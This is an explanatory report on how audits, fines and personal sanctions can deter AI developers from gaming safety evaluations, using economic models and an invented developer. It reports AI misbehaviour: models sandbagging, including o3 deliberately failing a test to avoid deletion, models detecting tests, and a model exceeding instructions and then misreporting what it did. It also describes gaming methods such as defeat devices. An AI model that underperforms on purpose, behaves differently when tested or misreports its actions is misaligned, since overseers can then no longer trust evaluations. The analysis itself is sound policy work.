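# Deterring AI developers from gaming safety evaluations: audits, fines and personal sanctions

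## What gaming a safety evaluation means and when it pays

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model has dangerous abilities or behaves dangerously. Companies and governments use the results to decide whether a model is fit for release and what safeguards it needs. Developers, the companies that build the models, run many of these tests themselves and lose time and money when a result is bad. A developer can therefore profit from gaming an evaluation, which means improving the result without a matching improvement in safety. The practical question is what mix of audits, fines and penalties on individuals best deters gaming.

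### What the tests are and what hangs on them

In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien distinguishes two main kinds of test. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as answer questions about making a biological agent or break into an unfamiliar computer system. Propensity evaluations measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it resists shutdown, hides things from its users, or agrees with them when they are wrong.

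Testing directly whether a model can help build a weapon would be dangerous, so evaluators use proxy tasks. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that indicate whether it could do so, and try to get the model to perform them. If the model succeeds, the developer withholds it or addresses the risk before release. If it fails, the evaluators infer that it probably lacks the dangerous ability. That inference creates much of the opportunity for gaming, because a model can fail a proxy task for reasons unrelated to its ability.

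The developer may bring in an outside evaluator, such as the non-profit METR or the research group Apollo Research. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that these evaluators depend on the developer's goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. The developer also has considerable influence over what they test, when they test it, and what they publish.

Government institutes, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models, but they too rely on developers' consent. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the British institute would not get the two companies' new models. The White House wanted American officials to review the models first, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).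 The American tests are also voluntary. The White House settled a framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of 10 September, the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

An evaluator tries to find out what the model does, while an auditor, who must come from outside the company, checks whether the developer's results and safety claims are true. Brundage and colleagues argue that an auditor needs deep access to information that developers keep private. At the end of 2025, they judged that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist for the most advanced AI, and that most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer.

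Companies and governments nevertheless base highly consequential release decisions partly on evaluations, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in the second *International AI Safety Report*. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, for example, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. OpenAI has since overhauled its controls, but its requirements still vary with the level of risk it sees, as a company executive explained in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

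Safety test results can lead a developer to cancel a release. OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Testers had found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to give an accurate account of what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026).

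### Four forms of gaming

A developer wants its model to behave well on a propensity test but to fail a test of dangerous abilities. In an invented example, a developer called Larkfield wants to sell its model, Wren, by the summer.

Larkfield could train Wren on the test itself or on close copies of it. Suppose the evaluation consists of 500 requests for help with dangerous pathogens, and a model passes if it refuses 98 per cent of them. Engineers obtain the 500 requests, write a few thousand paraphrases, and train Wren to refuse those. Wren then passes, but it still answers a user who presents the same request as a homework exercise. The obvious defence is a held-out test, whose items the developer has not seen.

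A developer can also game an evaluation by submitting a version that differs from the one it sells. Larkfield gives a government institute a copy of Wren with a strict filter that blocks anything to do with malware, then loosens the filter at launch because paying programmers complain about it. More subtly, Larkfield could submit the same product it sells but build in a feature that turns on the strict filter whenever the questions look like a test. Such a feature is called a defeat device in vehicle-emissions law, and Volkswagen's diesel cars are the famous example.

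A developer can test a model weakly without any trickery, just by making too little effort. Getting a model to show its full ability, which researchers call elicitation, takes time and skill. Larkfield's hacking test gives Wren ten minutes and one try at each task, with no means of running code. Wren solves 5 of 100 tasks, and Larkfield reports a low risk. A criminal with proper tools and a weekend could get it to solve 60. For cases of misuse, Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving evaluators more than the public gets, such as a copy of the model without safety training and the means to train it further. Even so, it is hard to blame anyone for weak testing, since honest testers miss things too. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

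Developers can also game an evaluation when they report the results, which they commonly do in a document called a system card. Larkfield might run a test for deceptive behaviour five times, see Wren fail four of the runs, and report only the fifth. Or it might correctly report that outside experts found no serious risk, but omit that they had the model for only two days. Readers can seldom detect this because, as Brundage and colleagues observe, public documents rarely give the precise conditions of a test or enough detail to show whether a developer softened or withheld bad findings.

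### Safety training, and models that hold back

A score can rise after training without any gaming. Suppose that Wren at first refuses 70 per cent of dangerous requests, both on the official test and on a held-out one. If Larkfield trains it on a wide range of such requests and the figures rise to 95 and 93, that is ordinary safety work. Figures of 99 and 71 would mean gaming, even if the engineers did not intend it, because almost none of the improvement carries over to the held-out test. Figures of 99 and 85 would be a mix of the two, which is probably closer to real cases.

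So the definition depends on an action's effect, whatever the motive. But financial auditors distinguish sharply between error and fraud, as Brundage and colleagues note, and anyone who fines an AI developer will have to decide how much that distinction should affect the penalty.

Gaming by developers is harder to distinguish from the model's own behaviour. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) applies the phrase "evaluation gaming" to models that manipulate their own results to influence what people decide about them. In this report, "gaming" refers only to what developers do. A model that recognises it is being tested shows evaluation awareness, and one that scores below its true ability on a test of dangerous abilities is sandbagging. O'Brien describes an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model read that high scorers on a chemistry test would face deletion, worked out the right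 answers and submitted a failing score.

A developer can also design a model to sandbag, which makes it harder for outsiders to know why a model scored poorly. If Wren does badly on a hacking test, it may lack the skill, it may be holding back although nobody at Larkfield wanted it to, Larkfield may have trained it to hold back, or the testers may not have tried very hard. The score could be the same in all four cases.

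*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) offers a statistical test for distinguishing sandbagging from real inability, using only the sequence of rewards the model collects. But even a perfect test of this kind would show only that the model sandbagged, not who, if anyone, trained it to. The evidence for that lies in training data, internal test results and messages between staff, which developers have and outsiders mostly do not. Bengio and colleagues count this information gap among the main obstacles to managing AI risks.

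In an intermediate case, a developer that trains hard against its own tests might end up with a model that has learned to spot tests, even though nobody asked for that. A developer caught with a misleading result can therefore say it was unintended, sometimes truthfully, and a rule that punishes only proven intent will probably leave many cases unpunished.

### What a developer gains and what it risks

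The most obvious gain from gaming a safety evaluation is time. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks for safety and security work, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow if progress was unsatisfactory, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. OpenAI slowed the release of a new Astra model because of its "critical" cybersecurity capabilities, according to TechSpot. A developer that waits risks losing customers to one that does not. OpenAI has planned for that risk in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, after confirming that the risks have changed and saying so publicly.

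Gaming also saves money on safeguards. A developer that scores just under a threshold avoids the monitoring, access controls and security that a score just over it would trigger, and may avoid some legal duties as well. Gaming can also win over customers, insurers and investors, who will pay for safety if they believe in it. Brundage and colleagues argue that when these groups cannot check safety claims, careful developers bear the cost of safety while less cautious ones make similar claims and spend less. They also describe pressure on safety teams inside companies to narrow their tests or sign off early to meet a launch date.

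But gaming an evaluation can hurt a developer even without a regulator. A developer that fools its own test does not know how safe its model is, even though it sells the model and runs it on its own machines. It can run an honest test in private, but the results could then be used against it in a lawsuit. Employees may reveal the gaming, and customers may leave. Victims can sue under existing tort and contract law, though Bengio and colleagues warn that harms from AI are hard to trace to particular design choices. Part of the damage also falls on others. Brundage and colleagues cite the Three Mile Island accident, which hurt the whole nuclear industry, including companies with safer plants.

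Private costs do seem to have some effect. *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, from CBS News, quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". But cases like this reach the news because a developer acted on a bad result and admitted it, so they don't show how often developers fail to do so.

### The basic condition

The simplest economic account of the choice needs five quantities:

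- *a*, the audit rate: the chance that a given model or claim undergoes an audit.
- *d*, the detection power: the chance that an audit exposes gaming that has taken place.
- *p*, the detection probability: the chance that gaming comes to light and brings punishment. When audits are the only route, *p* = *a* × *d*.
- *g*, the gain from gaming: what the developer earns or saves by it.
- *F*, the penalty: the loss in money that follows exposure, here a fine.

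A developer that games collects *g* and loses *F* with probability *p*. On average it is better off by *g* − *p* × *F*, so gaming does not pay when

*p* × *F* > *g*.

The left-hand side is the expected penalty. Suppose Wren would earn Larkfield $5 million a week, and gaming gets it to market six weeks early, so *g* is $30 million. If a regulator audits one model in four, and an audit exposes gaming in four cases out of ten (*d* = 0.4), then *p* = 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. With a fine of $100 million, the expected penalty is only $10 million, and gaming leaves Larkfield $20 million better off on average. The fine would have to exceed $300 million to make gaming unprofitable. Alternatively, the regulator could keep the $100 million fine and audit every model, which raises *p* to 0.4 and the expected penalty to $40 million, enough to outweigh the gain. That works only if audits detect gaming often enough.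 If *d* is 0.1, auditing every model gives a *p* of only 0.1, and the fine must still exceed $300 million.

If there is also an independent 5 per cent chance that an employee exposes the gaming through a leak, *p* in the original case rises from 0.1 to 0.145, and the fine needed falls to about $207 million.

The condition assumes that Larkfield knows the odds, cares only about the average outcome, can pay the fine, and keeps the $30 million even when caught (if it must return the money, that sum belongs in *F*). It also assumes that the company decides as if it were one person, which is perhaps the most doubtful assumption. The manager who approves a weak test may collect a launch bonus and be working elsewhere by the time the company pays the fine. This is why there is interest in personal sanctions, which are penalties on an individual, such as a fine, loss of pay, a ban from office or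 prison.

### Where evidence can come from

Economic theory can show which combinations of *a*, *d* and *F* deter gaming under stated assumptions, and where a plausible policy would backfire, but it cannot supply the actual values. Experimenters can establish cause and effect by varying the chance of inspection or the size of a fine while holding the rest fixed. But their subjects are often people playing for small sums, whose situation is very different from that of a company with billions at stake.

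Statistical studies of regulators cover real firms and real fines, but inspectors tend to go where they expect trouble, and official records contain only the violations that somebody found. Court files and inquiries into emissions and product-safety cheating show who had the idea, what exposed it and who was penalized. But they cover only cheats who got caught, so they can't be used to estimate *p*.

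Evidence from AI itself is the most relevant, but there is the least of it. Researchers can measure how easily a developer could game a given test, and they can estimate *d* by measuring how often a given method of checking would expose the gaming. They have much less evidence on the effect of *F* because the laws that set penalties for AI developers are so new.

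## Theory of audit frequency and penalty size

In the condition *p* × *F* > *g*, only the product of detection probability and penalty matters, so a developer that cares about average outcomes will respond the same way whether a regulator doubles its audit rate or its fine. But audits take skilled people and months of work, while raising a fine in statute costs the regulator almost nothing.

### Becker's case for rare audits and high fines

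*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treats breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice. A person offends if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. Society bears the harm from offences (less whatever the offenders gain), the cost of catching and convicting people, and the cost of punishing them. A fine adds little to the cost of punishment because it only transfers money, whereas prison is expensive for both the state and the prisoner.

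Suppose offenders care only about the expected penalty. If the authorities halve the probability of detection, *p*, and double the fine, *F*, the expected penalty stays the same, and so do the number of offences and the harm, but the authorities spend less on catching people. They can repeat this step, so the cheapest policy is a detection probability close to zero with an enormous fine. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, give the example of a $4,000 fine with a 25 per cent chance of detection, which deters as well as a $10,000 fine with a 10 per cent chance because both have an expected value of $1,000.

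Suppose that Larkfield, the invented developer, would gain $200 million by gaming the evaluation of a new model. The regulator audits half of all models (*a* = 0.5), and an audit exposes gaming in four cases out of ten (*d* = 0.4), so *p* = 0.2 and the fine must exceed $1 billion to deter gaming. If the industry releases 40 such models a year and an audit costs $5 million, the regulator spends $100 million a year on 20 audits. If it audited only two models a year, it would spend $10 million, but *p* would fall to 0.02 and the fine would have to exceed $10 billion. In theory, the two policies deter equally well, and the second saves $90 million a year.

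Becker recognised that the argument depends on offenders' attitudes to risk. Offenders who dislike risk fear a rare, huge fine more than a certain fine of the same average value, which strengthens the case for rare, huge fines. For offenders who like risk, a rise in *p* deters more than an equal percentage rise in *F*. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly think certainty of punishment matters more than severity, which in his framework implies that offenders like risk. Some AI developers may well behave as if they do. For example, a start-up that expects to fail unless it launches first has little to lose from a fine it could not pay.

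### Why fines stop short of the maximum

A developer cannot pay a fine larger than its wealth. Polinsky and Shavell (2005) build this limit into *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* and conclude that the law will deter some harmful acts too little. If Larkfield can pay at most $3 billion, *p* must be at least 0.067, which means auditing one model in six when *d* is 0.4 and two in three when *d* is 0.1. If it can pay at most $400 million and *d* is 0.4, even auditing every model is not enough, because the expected penalty is $160 million against a gain of $200 million. The regulator would need audits that expose gaming more than half the time. A legal cap on fines has the same effect as a shortage of assets, even for rich companies.

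Risk aversion is another reason to keep fines below the maximum, although a fairly weak one here. *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1979) first showed that when people dislike risk, the best fine may be well below the maximum. Some people will still commit the act, and society should count the harm they suffer from bearing a small risk of ruin. But the paper's argument concerned acts that are sometimes worth committing, such as breaking a contract when performance would cost more than it is worth to the other side. Gaming a safety evaluation is hard to put in that category.

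Kaplow (1989), in *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, extended the argument to acts that society would like to stop altogether. In one of his numerical examples, each act does harm of 1, nine people in ten would gain 0.1 from it, and one in ten would gain 1. Everyone starts with wealth of 12. Deterring everyone would cost more than 0.94 per head, using up almost all the benefit. The best policy deters only the people with small gains, with a detection probability of about 0.6 per cent and a fine of 9.84, although offenders could pay about 11.9. The lower fine reduces the risk borne by the tenth who still offend. Kaplow finds that the maximum fine is best when enforcement is cheap enough to deter everyone, because nobody then pays it.

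Shareholders in an AI company can also spread their risk over many companies, so the company has less reason than a person to avoid the risk of a rare loss. Kaplow doubts that concern about risk could justify fines so low that raising them slightly would add only trivial risk. By that reasoning, a regulator would need some other justification for fining a large developer only a few million dollars.

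A more serious difficulty is that Becker's basic argument treats the probability of conviction, *p*, and the penalty, *F*, as independent, but judges and juries may hesitate to impose a penalty they think extreme. Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, showed that under a "reasonable doubt" standard the probability of conviction falls as the penalty rises, so setting the maximum penalty for every offence may encourage crime. He concluded that fines should rise with the severity of the offence.

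A larger fine could weaken deterrence if it made judges more reluctant to impose it. Let *q* be the chance that a penalty survives the legal process once an audit has exposed gaming. Polinsky and Shavell (1990), in *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines*, likewise multiply the chance of detection by the chance that a penalty follows. With *a* × *d* = 0.2, a fine of $1.2 billion and *q* = 0.9, the expected penalty is $216 million, and Larkfield tests honestly. If tripling the fine to $3.6 billion makes judges so reluctant that *q* drops to 0.25, the expected penalty falls to $180 million and gaming becomes profitable. Polinsky and Shavell also point out that offenders may work harder to avoid detection when the fine is higher, which would lower *p* again.

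Andreoni's mechanism is probably weaker where a regulator can impose a fine on less proof than a criminal court needs. It still applies, because evidence of gaming is often ambiguous and a developer facing a fine of several billion dollars will hire good lawyers to emphasize that ambiguity.

Marginal deterrence is another reason not to use the maximum fine for everything. It means keeping penalties higher for worse acts than for lesser ones, so that a person who breaks the rules has a reason to do less damage. Stigler (1974) made an early case for it in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, an essay from 1970, and Mookherjee and Png returned to it in 1994. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) illustrate it in *law, public enforcement of* with a polluter that can release a small or a large amount into a river.

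Suppose Larkfield can gain $180 million by reporting its test results selectively, or $300 million by building in a defeat device. The law caps fines at $800 million, and *p* is 0.2 for both. If the regulator imposes the maximum fine for either offence, the expected penalty is $160 million. Larkfield then expects to net $20 million from selective reporting and $140 million from the defeat device, so it chooses the device. Cutting the fine for selective reporting to $100 million would steer Larkfield to that lesser offence, but only by raising its expected net gain from selective reporting to $160 million.

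Polinsky and Shavell recognise this conflict and note that detecting the worse act more often can also achieve marginal deterrence. If auditors concentrate on defeat devices and raise *p* for them to 0.4, the expected penalty becomes $320 million and using a device is no longer profitable, even if the fine for selective reporting stays at the maximum. Most audits will not be so specialised, however, because an auditor who reads training records and test logs may find any kind of gaming. When one enforcement effort covers many offences, Polinsky and Shavell find that the best fine rises with the harm and reaches the maximum only for the more harmful acts.

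### Setting the fine by harm or by gain

The standard formula for a fine in this literature is *h*/*p*, where *h* is the harm from the act and *p* is the chance of detection. If the harm is $1,000 and the chance of detection is 25 per cent, the fine is $4,000, so the offender expects to pay $1,000 on average. Only someone who would gain more than that goes ahead. Economists like this result because it allows acts that do more good than harm. For example, a factory should perhaps pollute a little and pay the fine if avoiding that pollution would be enormously expensive.

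Alternatively, a regulator can set the fine just above *g*/*p*, which makes the offence unprofitable regardless of the harm it does. This suits gaming better, because if waiting for an honest test harms the public more than it protects them, the developer can argue openly for a looser threshold. An open change of the rules could bring any benefit that faking the result would, without misinforming everyone else. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that if society gives no weight to offenders' gains from some kind of conduct, it will want more deterrence, possibly to the point of deterring that conduct completely.

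The choice makes a large practical difference. If a gamed evaluation does $50 million of expected harm and *p* is 0.2, the harm-based fine is $250 million. Larkfield expects to pay $50 million and gains $200 million, so it games the test. At the other extreme, a model that might help someone start an epidemic could do so much expected harm that no company could pay *h*/*p*. Nobody can estimate that harm with much confidence, but an accountant can estimate the revenue from launching a month early fairly well.

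Setting the fine above *g*/*p* is also fairly safe as long as the regulator punishes only those who break a clear rule. In an example from Polinsky and Shavell's 1998 survey, a precaution costs $700 and would prevent $1,000 of harm. If the chance of detection is 25 per cent, any fine above $2,800 persuades people to take the precaution, and a much larger fine does no harm because they can avoid it by complying. The cheapest way to secure compliance is then to combine the highest possible fine with the lowest probability of detection that still deters, regardless of people's attitudes to risk. So *g*/*p* is a minimum for the fine, and any case for a maximum has to rest on other grounds, such as limited assets, reluctant courts or mistakes.

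Taking back the gain is therefore not enough to deter gaming. If exposure costs Larkfield only the $200 million it made by gaming, then *F* = *g*, and gaming pays whenever *p* is below 1.

A regulator usually doesn't know *g*, though, which varies between developers and launches. A fixed fine that deters a small company may be trivial for a large one. A fine linked to the model's revenue in its first months would match the gain more closely, although it would leave out savings on safeguards and money raised from investors.

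Punishing a developer for gaming an evaluation, rather than for a resulting accident, also helps when the developer has limited assets. Polinsky and Shavell observe that a penalty for a dangerous act can be lower than a penalty for the resulting harm and deter equally well, because expected harm is smaller than actual harm. Suppose a gamed evaluation creates one chance in a thousand of a $100 billion disaster. A penalty for the disaster would have to be at least $100 billion, which the developer probably doesn't have. The expected harm is $100 million, so with *p* = 0.2 a fine of $500 million for the act would reflect the same harm, and the regulator could raise the fine above $1 billion to remove Larkfield's gain.

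### Wrongful findings

Auditors will sometimes accuse an honest developer of gaming the evaluation. For example, if a held-out test happens to be harder than the official one, a properly trained model might refuse 95 per cent of dangerous requests on the official test and 85 per cent on the held-out one. An auditor could easily mistake that gap for gaming.

Let *e* be the probability that an honest developer ends up with the penalty. Honesty now costs *e* × *F* on average, while gaming yields *g* − *p* × *F*. Honesty is better when

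(*p* − *e*) × *F* > *g*.

Deterrence depends on how much gaming raises the chance of punishment. With *p* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.05, the fine must exceed about $1.33 billion to deter Larkfield from seeking the $200 million gain, up from $1 billion without mistakes. If *e* were as high as *p*, no fine would work, since Larkfield would face the same risk whether or not it gamed the evaluation. Polinsky and Shavell add that mistaken convictions discourage people from useful activity, and that fear of a false finding can lead them to excessive precautions.

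It might seem that more frequent audits would expose honest developers to a greater expected loss. In this simple model they do not. Let *w* be the chance that an audit of an honest developer ends in a wrongful finding, so that *e* = *a* × *w*. If the regulator sets the smallest fine that deters, the honest developer's expected loss is

*e* × *F* = *w* × *g* / (*d* − *w*).

The expected loss does not depend on the audit rate if the fine is adjusted to match. In the example, where *w* is 0.1, the loss is about $67 million per model whether the regulator audits half the models with a $1.33 billion fine or all of them with a $667 million fine. With better audits, where *d* = 0.8 and *w* = 0.05, the loss falls to about $13 million.

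Equal average fines can carry different risks, however. A 5 per cent chance of losing $1.33 billion is worse for a cautious company than a 10 per cent chance of losing half as much, and a small developer might not survive the larger fine. In *The Cost of Antitrust Deterrence*, Block and Sidak similarly argue that exorbitant penalties with a minimal chance of enforcement are a poor use of resources against price fixing, because prosecutors and judges sometimes mistake legitimate competition for collusion. The same is probably true of AI audits while they remain error-prone.

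### Delay

A developer benefits from gaming an evaluation as soon as it launches the model, but investigations and appeals can delay the fine for years. If the company can earn a return of *r* a year on the money in the meantime, a fine of *F* due in *t* years is equivalent to paying *F*/(1 + *r*)^*t* today. At 10 per cent a year, a dollar of fine due in five years is equivalent to 62 cents today, so the fine needed to deter Larkfield rises from $1.33 billion to $2.15 billion. At 20 per cent, which a fast-growing company might expect to earn, it rises to about $3.3 billion.

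The regulator can offset the effect of delay on a fine by charging interest from the date of the offence, provided the interest rate is close to the developer's rate of return. Interest doesn't help if the company has run out of money by the time it loses its appeal, or if the manager responsible left years ago.

The table gives the required fine for the $200 million gain under different assumptions, with a return of 10 per cent a year.

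| Audit rate (*a*) | Detection power (*d*) | Wrongful findings per audit of an honest developer (*w*) | Delay | Fine must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | None | $1.00 billion |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | None | $1.33 billion |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5 years | $2.15 billion |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5 years | $1.07 billion |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 5 years | $0.92 billion |

Doubling the detection power helps a little more than doubling the audit rate, because extra audits also bring extra wrongful findings.

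### When the regulator decides case by case

All of this assumes that the regulator sets an audit rate and keeps to it. Suppose instead that it decides separately for each model, weighing the cost of an audit against what the audit is likely to find. If developers never game evaluations, audits waste money and the regulator stops doing them. Developers then start gaming, audits become worthwhile again, and developers stop. Game theorists call this an inspection game. It has only one equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side wants to change. The equilibrium is mixed: the regulator audits at random and developers game at random, each with a probability that leaves the other side indifferent between its two options.

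Larkfield is indifferent when the expected penalty equals the gain, so the audit rate must be

*a* = *g* / (*d* × *F*).

Now let *C* be the cost of an audit, *V* the value to the regulator of exposing a case of gaming, and *x* the share of developers that game. The regulator is indifferent when *x* × *d* × *V* = *C*, so

*x* = *C* / (*d* × *V*).

With a $1 billion fine, the audit rate is 0.5 as before. If an audit costs $5 million and the regulator values exposing a gaming developer at $100 million, one developer in eight games its evaluations. Doubling the fine to $2 billion halves the audit rate to 0.25, so the regulator spends less on audits. The share of developers that game remains one in eight, because *F* does not appear in the second formula.

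In *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, Tsebelis (1990) derived this result for criminals and the police, and concluded that reducing crime requires changing the police's payoffs. In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, Tsebelis (1989) called the opposite view the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can treat rain as a fixed probability, but a driver deciding whether to speed faces police who respond to what drivers do.

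In the AI example, the formula for *x* implies that cheaper or better audits would reduce gaming. Raising *d* from 0.4 to 0.8 halves the share of developers gaming evaluations, to one in sixteen, and also halves the audit rate.

The result holds only for fines above *g*/*d*, which is $500 million here. Below that, Larkfield games even when it is certain to face an audit, so raising the fine past that point does matter. The result also depends on *V* staying the same when *F* rises. A regulator that keeps the fines it collects, or wins praise for big cases, will have more reason to audit when fines are high, so gaming will fall. *Does Punishment Matter?* revises Tsebelis's game using mainly British studies and finds that the severity of punishment may affect offending, though less reliably than rewarding people who obey the law.

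Paying the auditor for each case it exposes may not make it monitor more closely. Buechel and Muehlheusser (2014), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, studied an authority that delegates monitoring and sees only how many offenders the monitor catches. Suppose there are 100 developers, whose gains from gaming are spread evenly between zero and the size of the fine. A monitor that catches one in five of those that game leaves 80 gaming and reports 16 cases, while one that catches four in five leaves 20 gaming and also reports 16. The authority can't tell the two monitors apart, and the lax one has done less work. They show that a harsher punishment can reduce deterrence in this setting, because it lowers the maximum intensity of monitoring that the authority can induce.

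Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the mixed equilibrium to the training of AI models. One model, the solver, answers a question, and another, the auditor, decides whether to send the answer for closer checking. A larger penalty for the solver lowers the audit rate but does not change how often the solver behaves well, which depends only on the auditor's gains and losses. If the auditor gains 10 points for a correct catch, loses 1 for each audit and loses a further 2 for a false alarm, the solver behaves well 75 per cent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues found that the equilibrium is not generally stable, so their system keeps adjusting both models' rewards during training. On programming tasks, the system cut false answers by up to 52 per cent. A legislature cannot adjust a regulator's incentives from week to week in this way.

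### Binding the regulator to an audit rate

The usual answer to Tsebelis is that the regulator should commit to an audit rate in advance. If it announces that it will audit 51 per cent of models and everyone believes it, the expected penalty under a $1 billion fine is $204 million, and Larkfield prefers to be honest. The regulator spends about the same as in the mixed equilibrium, but no developer that stands to gain $200 million or less games its evaluations, whereas one in eight did in that equilibrium. Commitment also makes the size of the fine matter again. With a $2 billion fine, a credible promise to audit 26 per cent of models would be enough, much as Becker's argument implies.

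Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, use the term leadership for an inspector announcing its procedure in advance, and consider it a natural fit for inspection. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, such an announcement leads the inspected party to comply even when inspectors can raise false alarms.

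The regulator should announce the rate of audits but not which models it will pick. How it picks them also matters. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector with a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer series of periods. An inspector who commits to the right random schedule gets legal behaviour for as long as inspections remain, but after that the other side can violate freely. Suppose there is one audit for two equally valuable releases, and the penalty equals the reward for an undetected violation. The inspector then audits the first release with probability one third and otherwise saves the audit for the second. If the inspector audits the first release, the developer knows that nobody will check the second. A regulator could avoid this by drawing lots separately for every release, though its costs would then vary from year to year.

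In *Governing AI Forgetting*, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared disclosed and undisclosed auditing in a case close to AI evaluation. When people ask a company to delete their data, it may have to remove the data's influence from a trained model, which is called machine unlearning. Thorough unlearning makes the model less accurate, so the company has a reason to do it badly, and an auditor may not detect this. Lin and colleagues proved that disclosed auditing is more cost-effective, even though secrecy gives the auditor an informational advantage. In their experiments on real data, disclosed auditing left both the auditor and the company better off than the best earlier approach.

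A regulator's promise to keep auditing is hard to keep, however. If the promise deters gaming, nearly every audit comes back clean, and a finance ministry will question spending $100 million a year on them. Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, lists further reasons why commitment can fail, including political pressure and the difficulty of proving in court that someone broke a promise to act at random. Reputation can help when a regulator deals with many firms. In Ahmadzadeh's model, a regulator that can bind itself to standards but not to inspections can also commit to a penalty standard that applies whenever it skips a required inspection. This standard is so strict that the firm refuses to operate, so the regulator gains nothing from skipping. For AI, the equivalent might be a rule that a model selected for audit cannot go on sale until the audit is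 complete.

Leshem and Tabbach point out in *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* that commitment also has a drawback, because a regulator that fixes its enforcement in advance cannot then adjust it to the violations that occur. An AI regulator that receives a credible leak about one developer would want to audit that developer at once. It could do so without breaking its promise to the others if it committed to a fixed minimum audit rate and kept separate money for audits on suspicion.

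## Theory of firms that can fool the test

The detection power of an audit, *d*, has so far been a fixed number, but a developer can spend money to lower it, which economists call avoidance. Larkfield could scatter its training records across systems that auditors find hard to search, keep awkward decisions out of writing, or pay engineers to hide a defeat device more carefully.

### Paying for concealment

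*Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) models offenders who can spend money to reduce their chance of being caught and fined. This spending produces nothing of value, and offenders spend more when fines are larger. Malik concludes that the best fine is not necessarily the highest possible one.

Suppose that Larkfield again stands to gain $200 million by gaming an evaluation, and that the regulator audits half of all models. Without concealment, *d* is 0.4 and any fine above $1 billion deters Larkfield. If Larkfield spends *k* million dollars on concealment, *d* falls to 0.4/(1 + *k*/20). The first $20 million halves *d*, and each further million lowers it by less. Larkfield chooses the *k* that minimises its concealment spending plus its expected penalty.

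| Fine | Concealment spending | Detection power (*d*) | Expected penalty | Total cost of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.4 billion | $20 million | 0.20 | $40 million | $60 million |
| $0.9 billion | $40 million | 0.13 | $60 million | $100 million |
| $1.6 billion | $60 million | 0.10 | $80 million | $140 million |
| $2.5 billion | $80 million | 0.08 | $100 million | $180 million |
| $3.6 billion | $100 million | 0.07 | $120 million | $220 million |

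Quadrupling the fine from $0.4 billion to $1.6 billion only doubles the expected penalty. To deter Larkfield, the fine must now exceed about $3 billion, three times as much as before.

If the law caps fines at $2.5 billion, the regulator should not necessarily set them that high. Raising the fine from $1.6 billion to $2.5 billion deters developers that would gain between $140 million and $180 million from gaming. Those with more to gain keep gaming and each spend another $20 million on hiding it. If most developers are like Larkfield, the higher fine mainly increases concealment, and auditors find out less.

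In this example a higher fine at least makes gaming less attractive. Nussim and Tabbach (2009), in *Deterrence and avoidance*, show that harsher punishment or more enforcement can fail to deter, and may even increase crime, when one investment in concealment covers several offences. Suppose Larkfield could game two evaluations, one worth $150 million and the other $60 million, with a separate fine for each. The detection probability is 0.2 for each, or 0.05 if Larkfield first spends $110 million on a system that hides both. With a fine of $400 million, its best choice is to game only the first evaluation, without the system, for an average net gain of $70 million. If the fine rises to $600 million, that plan yields only $30 million, while buying the system and gaming both evaluations yields $40 million. The higher fine therefore doubles the number of gamed evaluations. Larkfield stops gaming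 only if the fine is $1 billion or more.

Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) found a similar effect in a model of price fixing, where a higher fine can lead cartels to overcharge more. In their model, this happens only when a leniency programme lets cartel members reduce their penalties by confessing. A developer that games its own evaluation has no conspirators in other companies, so the result may not apply here.

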